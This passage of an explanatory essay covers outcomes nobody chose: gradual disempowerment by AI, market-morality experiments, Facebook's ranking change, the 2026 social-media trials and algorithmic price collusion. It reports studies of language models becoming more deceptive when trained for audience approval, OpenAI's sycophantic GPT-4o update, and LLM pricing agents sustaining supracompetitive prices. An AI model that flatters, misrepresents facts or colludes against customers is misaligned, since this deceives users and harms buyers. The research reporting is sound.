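Another part of Christiano's post is closer to Alexander's view. Christiano compares the training of AI systems to competitive economies and natural ecosystems, because all three can favour whatever is good at gaining influence. If training produced systems that were good at gaining influence and people came to depend on them, it might be too late to remove them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explains that AI systems would by then be doing almost everything in the world and could stop people from reversing the change. He was describing what would happen if people failed to make AI systems do what people want, which he did not consider the most likely outcome.

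*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on human work. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Ordinary people have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their labour.

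If AI systems can do almost any job better and more cheaply, that protection weakens. Firms that keep people in charge of investments and supplies will lose business to firms that let AI systems decide. Wages shrink, and consumers lose influence. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies have more money to spend on shaping laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues consider a milder version, in which people remain well off through benefits or the shares they own but direct less and less of the economy. In the harsher version, people can no longer afford land and energy because AI systems outbid them.

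Both versions are forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. In terms of the game, Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms will lose their slack and that governments will stop enforcing the rules that could replace it. It is fairly easy to see how cheap machine labour would reduce slack. The prediction about governments is more speculative, because it depends on how voters and politicians respond over many years, and both could act while people still have most of the power.

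### Experiments on people

Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether markets make people more willing to cause harm in *Morals and Markets* (2013). Participants could either take money or save a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would have killed if there had been no experiment. When people decided alone, 46% took €10 and let the mouse die. In another condition, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Here 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, the share was 76%.

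Most of the increase appeared when there was one buyer and one seller, so neither had a competitor. People may have felt less guilty because someone else shared the decision, or because bargaining drew their attention to the price. Either explanation would count against markets, but neither is the trap Alexander describes.

Later researchers questioned the finding itself. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, attribute the difference to repetition, because people in the markets faced the decision repeatedly. When they had people decide repeatedly outside a market, moral behaviour declined too. Matthias Sutter and colleagues (2020), in *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?*, found that people trade less when a trade harms someone else, but that prices depend mostly on the structure of the market. A low price therefore doesn't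 show that traders have stopped caring about the harm.

The largest test is *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), by Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues. They asked research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, picked 45 of the 95 designs at random, and assigned 18,123 participants among them. Competition made behaviour slightly worse overall, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect that size, a random person from the competitive group would behave less morally than a random person from the other group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Results also varied considerably between designs, so a single experiment such as the one with the mice is a poor guide.

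These studies have limited bearing on the trap because they mostly measure whether competition changes how people behave over a few minutes, and no participant goes bankrupt for behaving kindly. The owners in the game still rank by clicks even though their values never change. Competition could therefore have a small effect on individual morals and a large effect on which firms survive.

### Language models and simulated audiences

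*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether language models become less honest when trained to win over an audience. Two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches, and social media posts about news stories. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the facts they received. GPT-4o-mini then acted as the audience. It played twenty characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and chose between two versions of each text.

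El and Zou used two forms of training. In the simpler one, they trained each model further on the versions that most characters preferred. In the other, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked texts about new products, candidates and stories for several kinds of harm. The table gives the share it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

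| What the checker flagged | Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
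| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but several of the large percentage increases come from very small numbers. Llama's 14% increase in misrepresentation means about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of texts three times, and the whole increase comes from one of those rounds. In the other two, it flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training.

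The checker looked for any number that did not appear in the source, and "disinformation" is a strong word for that. In one example, Qwen or Llama wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news story reported at least 78. Readers should be able to trust such a figure, but this error is very different from a campaign of lies.

The abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was by pairing some gains with harms measured in different models. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two separately trained versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 had 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the version with 14.0% more had gained 5.9. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain of 4.9 with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism, although that version of Qwen had gained only 2.4. The social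 media figures do come from the same model. The abstract that El and Zou published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 keeps the same pairings. The gains measure how often a simulated audience chose the trained model's text, not actual sales or votes. A gain of 6.3 means that the audience chose it 56.3% of the time, when 50% would be a tie.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. The statistical test treats these choices as independent, but only 38 people made them, so the result is less certain than it appears. The result still suggests that a model can learn from simulated customers how to appeal to real ones.

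Winning did not always require more harm. When the characters had only an age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the trained models generally won at least as often as with the original audience. Misrepresentation again rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%, but disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Llama also won more approval from the original audience for its social media posts while inventing fewer figures.

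It is also doubtful that the experiment tests the effects of competition. During training, each model's text competed only with another text by the same model. A monopolist that wanted to please its customers could train a model the same way. To isolate the effect of competition, El and Zou needed a comparison group, such as models trained on an audience's ratings of single texts, but they report none. They also have no group trained on randomly chosen texts, which would show how much of the change comes from further training of any kind. Their result is therefore evidence about training for approval. Competition may explain why a company would train a model this way, but the experiment does not examine that decision.

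Both models were far smaller than the ones companies were selling in 2026, and the results may not carry over. A more capable model might more reliably follow the instruction to stay faithful, or it might invent more convincing details. The simulated customers could not look anything up, and El and Zou acknowledge that real ones might punish a false claim. OpenAI also turned away some business when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through its service, rejecting the election task as unsafe but accepting the other two.

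### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, using training based partly on users' approval. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing its release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

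Some of OpenAI's testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But the usual evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked it, and the company had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

The case is more realistic than El and Zou's simulation, but it is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and nobody can tell how much the ratings contributed. It also only partly fits the idea of a trap. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a model that flattered users, but people there chose the reward and released the model despite a warning. They withdrew it within days and stayed in business, so the company had enough slack to correct this mistake.

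The flattery was so obvious that customers complained in public. A company that ignored them would have risked losing them to a rival, so competition probably favoured the correction. If the flattery had been subtle enough for people to enjoy it without noticing, they would not have complained, and their ratings would have reinforced it.

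## The view that owners, designers and lawmakers did choose

Critics of the phrase "no one chose it" think most supposedly unchosen outcomes, like OpenAI's flattering update, result from particular people's decisions. They argue that certain people set the system's aim, learned what it was doing and left it running, which is close enough to choosing that those people owe an explanation. The critics don't usually claim that anyone wanted the harm.

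### Whoever picks the objective

An engineer who sets a program to sort posts by clicks knows that it will promote whatever gets the most clicks. On this view, the person who chooses an objective also chooses its foreseeable results.

Kasy argues that the people in a position to choose are those who control the "means of prediction", chiefly data and computing infrastructure. Readers of a feed supply much of the data but have no say in what the software does with it. Kasy presumes that private companies mainly maximise profit, in which case their managers' ethical commitments will be cosmetic, or will last only as long as they help to avoid a lawsuit, a boycott or bad press.

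This makes it hard to use Kasy's argument to blame managers. He calls people bound by profit maximisation "structurally incapable" of choosing technology that broadly improves welfare, which sounds like the argument from competition. But he adds that unions, journalists, courts and legislators can change what is profitable, and he wants the people a system affects to share control of its objective. On this view, lawmakers who leave the rules alone are among those who choose the outcome, much as Plant said of voters and the distribution of income.

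Kasy also describes a way to infer values from a decision. Economists can take the policies a society actually has and work out how much weight each person's welfare would need for those policies to be the right ones. He suggests that the weights measure whose interests the powerful represent. To apply the method to the invented feed, suppose the company scored each post by its clicks per thousand readers plus *w* times its average value rating. The clip would score 110 + 3*w* and the photographs 60 + 8*w*, so the clip comes first only if *w* is below 10. A company that knows the ratings and keeps the clip on top is acting as if one point in the average rating were worth fewer than 10 clicks per thousand readers. The calculation gives the weight that would justify the decision, whether or not anyone at the company had it in mind.

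The argument is weakest in assuming that the outcomes were foreseeable. Engineers who pick an objective for the first time may have little idea what will score well on it, and sometimes pursuing a proxy does no harm. The argument is much stronger against a company that has ranked by clicks for ten years than against one that began a month ago.

### What a company can intend

In a large firm, one team sets the target, another builds the model and a third reads the complaints, so it may be hard to find anyone who had the relevant aim. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can have judgements and intentions of its own, including ones none of its members holds.

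They rely on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors agree that their company should rank by clicks if and only if doing so would raise revenue, would not seriously harm readers and would be legal. Each director doubts a different condition.

| | Raises revenue? | Harmless? | Legal? | Rank by clicks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
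| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the conclusion, all three reject it. But the company has then accepted all three conditions and rejected what follows from them, which will cause trouble when a later decision rests on the same conditions. To keep its policy consistent, the board can vote on the conditions and act on the result. The company will then rank by clicks, hire people to do so and correct employees who don't, although every director thinks ranking by clicks is a mistake. According to List and Pettit, a body that forms goals and beliefs and acts on them in this way has intentions. They would hold it responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes.

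The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez replies that talk of corporate intentions is only a manner of speaking, because companies have no minds. If List and Pettit are right, a company can't show that an outcome was unchosen by pointing out that no individual employee wanted it. But their argument doesn't establish that the company in the table wanted quarrels, because its intention is to rank by clicks. The theory is hardly needed for some firms. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, so his own intentions often determine whether an outcome was chosen.

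### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

An effect is harder to call an accident when somebody has measured it and left it in place. Critics often cite the change that Zuckerberg announced in January 2018, when he told Facebook's product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of helping people find relevant content. Users would see more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and news outlets. He expected people to spend less time on the site but thought they would spend it better. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the news feed, explained that Facebook would favour posts likely to start conversations. It would also continue to demote posts that goaded people into commenting, so the company foresaw some gaming from the beginning.

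In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the ones about the ranking change in the *Wall Street Journal* that September. As a proxy for meaningful interaction, Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a significant comment, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. A long quarrel under a post could score very well. The company also had a motive it had not stressed in public. Users had been commenting and posting less, and employees feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook.

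Facebook's researchers then found side effects. Political parties in Europe told them that attacks now spread further, and the social media team of one Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. Employees also found that misinformation and hostile content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2020 Facebook removed a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare, but only for civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it would materially reduce meaningful social interaction, as measured by the points.

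Facebook disputed the conclusions people drew from this. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the *Journal* that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. A spokesperson said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Zuckerberg wrote in October 2021 that the company had made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on the site. He said it was illogical to think that Facebook pushed angry posts for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside them.

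The documents support the claim that by 2020 the people in charge of the formula knew about a particular side effect, had a partial remedy, and limited the remedy's use to protect the measure that caused the side effect. They don't support the broader claim that Facebook set out to make people angry. Haugen was a critic and chose which documents to copy, so the full record might look better for the company. Researchers have to run experiments on feeds to learn whether the change made anyone's politics more hostile.

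### Opacity as a decision

The public learned about the points because one employee copied the files. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues that secrecy of this kind matters more than the technical difficulty of explaining a system. Cofone points out that engineers who can't explain a particular answer can still report what data they used and how often the system is wrong. In other cases, an expert could understand the system, but the people it affects lack the training, or the owner declines to disclose it.

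His main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The news outlet STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against a denial won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. We can't infer from the success rate how many of all the denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, the company could have reported both figures without publishing any code. It fought for years to limit disclosure, until a federal court in March 2026 ordered it to produce internal documents.

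Companies usually defend secrecy by saying that rivals would copy the formula or that users would game it. Cofone accepts that the first worry is often legitimate in consumer markets. He thinks gaming is a danger only when people can easily change what the system measures without any real improvement. Someone who pays her bills on time to raise her credit score, for example, has become a better borrower. Feeds are a harder case for him because filming a quarrel is easy and improves nothing. A platform therefore has a respectable reason to hide its exact weights, but much less reason to hide how readers rated what they saw.

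Owners who try to stop people from gaming their algorithms also have to make more choices. Slee (2019) argues in *The Incompatible Incentives of Private Sector AI* that once people adapt to an algorithm, its owner has to write and enforce rules about acceptable behaviour, and so ends up governing its users. Facebook did this when it ruled that comments obtained by goading were not meaningful. After that, it could hardly claim that the order of posts simply emerges from what users do.

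Owners can also choose complexity. Kasy notes that deep learning works best on large, rich datasets, and that simpler methods often do better on the smaller ones common in education and the job market. An employer who buys a deep network to sort 500 applicants may get worse predictions and no explanations. When a complex model is more accurate, as it may well be for a feed, the owner has decided to accept opacity in exchange for accuracy.

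### The trials of 2026

American courts have begun to examine what platforms knew. By June 2026 plaintiffs had more than 3,300 cases pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*. The plaintiffs allege that Meta, YouTube's owner Google, Snap and TikTok designed features such as endless feeds and autoplay to make young people use their apps compulsively, which the companies deny.

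The first case to reach a jury was in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old woman, whose lawyers called her Kaley, said she had used YouTube from the age of 6 and Instagram from 9, and that addictive use had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. In March a majority of the jurors found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing and operating their platforms. They also found that both companies knew of possible harm to minors and failed to warn adequately, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. They awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment, and held Meta 70% responsible.

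Kaley had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that social media had caused her illness, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Jurors had to ignore what the posts and videos contained, because Section 230 of a 1996 law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

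The News International's *Addictive by design* reported that the jury had found the platforms "intentionally built to be addictive". A finding of negligence doesn't require that intention. The jurors also found "malice, oppression or fraud", which allowed them to award punitive damages, but under California law malice can mean either an intent to injure people or a conscious disregard for their safety.

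Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of its content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Both companies appealed in July, so a higher court could still overturn the verdict.

New Mexico sued Meta under different laws. In March a jury decided that the company had misrepresented the safety of Facebook and Instagram for young users, and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, held that Meta had created a public nuisance. According to Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (2026), he compared the effects of its platforms to pollution spreading from a factory. He ordered it to pay another $567 million and imposed monthly limits on teenagers' use.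 Meta said it would appeal. A later penalty of $25 billion in the same state concerned data privacy and hate speech, not addictive design, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

Most of the other prominent cases ended without a finding. Meta settled with nearly every state in August, for $17.1 billion according to *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026), though other reports say $18 billion. Tennessee, whose own case was already being tried, also settled before the jury reached a verdict. Instagram's top data scientist had testified there that the company wanted more "sessions" from teenagers, not more time in the app, though he admitted that their time in the app had been rising (Law360, *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). A safety executive could not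 "rule out" addiction but saw evidence only of "problematic use" (Law360, *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*).

A second Los Angeles trial collapsed in early November, when Snap became the last of the four companies to settle. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that settling before a trial spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view. A settlement, though not an admission, can therefore be another decision to withhold information.

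Lawmakers' earlier choices also limited the New Mexico ruling. Biedscheid declined to order changes to Meta's algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay, partly because of Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech. He also thought a 1998 children's privacy law prevented him from ordering stricter age checks. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained that New Mexico had not updated its consumer law since 1970. The Congress that passed Section 230 in 1996 could not have had today's feeds in mind. Later Congresses have watched those feeds for years and kept the law, although members who wanted to replace it would have needed a majority, and no ordinary statute can override the constitution.

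### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

Philosophers often say that a person intends an effect if it is her goal or her means of reaching it. They illustrate this with two pilots. One bombs a weapons factory and expects to kill people who live nearby, while the other bombs those people's homes to terrify the government into surrender. If the residents had all left, the first pilot's plan would still work and the second's would fail. Many people think the second pilot acts worse even if both kill the same number of people. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw no such difference, and thought moral discussion should count a consequence as intended whenever a person foresees it as certain or probable.

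The pilots' test classes the car-park clip as a side effect of seeking clicks. Compulsive use is harder to classify. If a company wants more sessions, a teenager who opens the app forty times a day because she can't stop is giving it what it wants. The company can reply that it wanted her visits, not her compulsion. Philippa Foot mocked a similar defence by imagining people who dynamite a man stuck in the mouth of a cave and say they meant only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Visits are easier to separate from compulsion than being blown to pieces is from dying. If a company could identify compulsive users and stopped sending them notifications, even though it lost sessions, that would be good evidence that it wasn't relying on compulsive use.

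Even for people who accept the distinction, the fact that a harm was only foreseen does not completely excuse it. The first pilot still needs a target important enough to justify the deaths, and he should accept some risk or sacrifice to reduce them. A doctor can justify nausea because the patient who suffers it also benefits from the treatment and has agreed to it. On a platform, the owners receive the revenue while a teenager may bear the harm, so the justification has to be much stronger. The company's efforts to reduce the harm then matter more than whether anyone wished for it. On this view, Facebook deserves some credit for its partial remedy of 2020, but its reason for going no further counts against it.

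People's use of the word "intentionally" is also an unreliable guide to what someone intended. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) told people in a New York park about a company chairman who approves a plan purely for profit and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the plan harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When the plan helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same. So someone who says that a platform deliberately addicted children may be judging how badly it behaved as much as describing what its managers had in mind.

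### Knowledge without full control

A company can know about a defect in its product without controlling the wider outcome the product contributes to. Facebook's managers could change how many points a comment earned, but not what Polish parties wanted to say or what voters saw on television. Meta makes the same argument about teenagers, saying that nobody can link their mental health to a single app. This is a good answer to anyone who blames one company for a national trend, but a poor one to Kaley, whose jury had to decide only whether each company was a substantial factor in her harm and could then divide the responsibility between them.

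Hindsight is a more general problem, since harms look more foreseeable after they have happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people about a city's decision on whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those judging in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had followed called the decision not to pay negligent. Jurors in 2026 had heard years of public worry about teenagers and phones that Instagram's early designers had not heard. A firm with hundreds of researchers will also have memos warning of many different harms, and lawyers will find the one that came true. We should therefore be cautious about what Facebook should have foreseen in January 2018. This caution hardly applies to the decisions of 2020, because by then employees were describing effects they had already observed.

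Companies can also say that they don't set the terms on which their rivals compete. According to WLRN's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026), Biedscheid cited harm to Meta's competitive position as one reason for leaving its feeds alone, and called age checks for Meta but not its rivals "inequitable and unduly injurious". Meta's settlement with the states partly addresses this problem. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that $5 billion of the money depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, which gives the states a strong reason to bind those rivals too.

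Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so it could lose many teenage sessions without any danger of closing. Its own witness, the executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm, told the Tennessee jury that protecting children protects the company's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. If that is true, competition did not stop the company from protecting children.

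Facebook's documents contain one direct test. Its researchers had found that posts which drew the angry emoji were especially likely to contain misinformation, and in September 2020 the company stopped giving that emoji any weight in the ranking. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. Facebook could apparently have made the change earlier without reducing activity. Zuckerberg evidently expected a wider limit on reshares to reduce activity more, and the company may have had less freedom to make that change.

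## Evidence from pricing algorithms

Prices are a good place to look for outcomes that nobody chose, because economists can often estimate what rival firms would charge if they competed. They call a price above that level supracompetitive. Firms have traditionally set such prices by meeting and agreeing on them, which is a crime in many countries. But rivals can also keep prices high by reacting to one another without agreeing or communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road might keep their prices high if each owner knows that the other will quickly match any price cut.

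If each firm leaves its prices to software that learns from experience, the software could settle on high prices that no manager asked for. Economists have looked for this in simulations and at petrol stations, and American courts have had to decide whether it breaks the law.

### Two programs in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two firms, each with its own pricing program. In every round, both programs set a price at the same time, and simulated customers buy one of the two products or neither. Nobody tells the programs how customers behave, and the programs cannot send each other messages.

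Each program uses a simple method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous round, and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updates the cell it has just used:

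new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the weight given to new experience (0.15 in the main experiment), and δ is the weight given to profit one round later (0.95). The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimated value.

The last term in the formula makes tacit collusion possible. Suppose that when a program undercuts its rival, the rival usually charges a low price in the next round. The program earns more in the round when it undercuts, but its later profits are likely to be lower, so its estimate of the value of undercutting falls. If this happens often enough, the program stops undercutting.

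Calvano and colleagues measure the result with an index:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 if the firms earn what they would by competing, and 1 if they earn what a single owner of both would. For a worked example, suppose that prices are in pounds, each unit costs £1 to supply and there are 1,000 potential customers. Under the model's demand formula, competing firms charge about £1.47 and earn £223 each per round. A single owner would charge about £1.93 and earn £337 from each product. In the main experiment the programs averaged 0.849 on the index, which corresponds to about £320 each:

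(320 − 223) / (337 − 223) = 97 / 114 ≈ 0.85

The programs captured about 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion offers. Their profits were about 44% above the competitive level, and a monopoly's would have been 51% above it.

### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't show that the programs were colluding. Two badly trained programs might overcharge because neither had learned that a lower price would earn more. In collusion, each firm keeps its price high because its rival would punish a price cut by responding in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round.

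Suppose both firms charge £1.78, the most common result when they settled on the same price, and earn £323 each. If one firm's program is forced to cut its price to £1.58 for one round, the firm earns about £355 in that round. In the next round, its rival cuts to about £1.54, and the first program, again choosing its own price, goes slightly below £1.58. The first firm's profit drops to roughly £250, so it has already lost more than it gained. Prices then climb back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

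The programs also priced more competitively when punishment could not work. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, so that later losses hardly counted, the index fell to 0.16. It was also low when the programs had no memory of the previous round's prices.

The two companies with rival feeds could threaten to retaliate permanently, but the pricing programs never learned to do so. The programs were still trying random prices while they learned, and with permanent retaliation, one random cut would have started a price war that neither could easily end. The comparison also shows that cooperation between rivals isn't good in itself, since it gave readers a better feed in the earlier example but makes customers pay more here.

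The index fell to 0.64 with three firms and to 0.56 with four. It also fell below 0.60 when a competitor entered and left the market at random. The greatest practical obstacle was the time the programs needed to settle, which with typical settings was about 850,000 rounds, or around eight years if they change prices every five minutes. Prices rose well before then, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index dropped to about 0.20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. A program can therefore take some of its learning into a real market, but it must learn to coordinate with each new rival.

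Nobody instructed these programs to collude, so the high prices fit the definition of an unchosen outcome. But someone had to design each program to remember its rival's price and to count later profits as well as immediate ones. Any competent engineer might do both without thinking about collusion. A firm that did so after reading the 2020 results could less plausibly claim that it could not have known high prices might follow.

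### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public body in real time since 2013. Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records to study how the software affected margins, the gap between a station's retail price and the wholesale price.

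The researchers had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred it from how prices behaved. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in a shorter article, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the team measured how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They found the week in which each of these four measures changed most sharply, and counted the station as an adopter if at least two of the changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software went on sale.

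A station that buys new software may also have an unusually good manager or a rival that is about to close. To separate the software's effect from such differences, the team used how widely the brand's other stations had adopted it. Headquarters sometimes help their stations pay for new technology, so a station is more likely to adopt if many others of its brand have done so. The team estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. This estimate could be wrong if the brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing policy at the same time.

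The most revealing comparison concerns places with only two stations. In a draft of the same paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported these changes in the average margin:

| Stations using the software | Change in margin, compared with places where neither used it |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | About 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre |

Where both stations adopted the software, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. Stations without a competitor in their postcode showed no significant change in average margin. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too. In the later version, which used somewhat different methods and added places with three stations, margins again rose only where every station had adopted the software, and the increase there was almost 40%.

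The timing also fits the simulations. In the draft, margins started to rise about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. By then, a station was more likely to respond immediately to its rival's price cut with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. These immediate responses mean that a station no longer wins customers by undercutting its rival, even though a driver might welcome the lower prices at the time.

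None of this proves that separate programs learned to collude. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. If both stations in a town used the same product, it might have coordinated their prices by design or through shared data, without two independent programs learning to punish each other. Clark and Ershov acknowledge they can't see which product each station used, and they want competition authorities to find out. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

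Publishing prices may itself have contributed to weaker competition. The government wanted to help motorists find cheap petrol, but the same data let software detect a rival's price cut within minutes. Hayek admired prices because people can learn from them how scarce things are, and here sellers can also learn from them that competing isn't worthwhile.

### Language models that set prices

A shop can ask a language model to set prices without first training it for 850,000 rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each firm in a market very similar to Calvano's. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes their experiment in detail and repeats it with a cheaper model.

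Each run lasted 300 rounds. The model received the market's recent history and notes it wrote to itself in the previous round. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer compared two sets of instructions. Both asked for the highest long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. One warned the model not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to explore and mentioned that a price below the competitor's can increase sales.

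Prices ended up above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. They were considerably higher with the warning about profitability, and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about competitors, so a small difference in ordinary wording could affect how much customers pay.

The models often wrote in their notes about wanting to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer returned finished runs to an earlier round, replaced the notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and had the model set prices again. It set higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer.

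Garra's results with DeepSeek-V3.1 were weaker. With the warning about profitability, average prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs. With the other instructions, this happened in only 29% of runs, and the average price was below the competitive level. The wording of the instructions affected both models' pricing, but the tendency to overcharge seems to vary a good deal between them.

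### Markets with different agents

In most of these experiments every firm uses the same program. Real competitors may buy their programs from different suppliers, have different data or care more about the next quarter than the next decade. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied such differences one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "myopic" agents to maximise it over a short one.

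| Firms in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more data about rivals' prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes | 21% |

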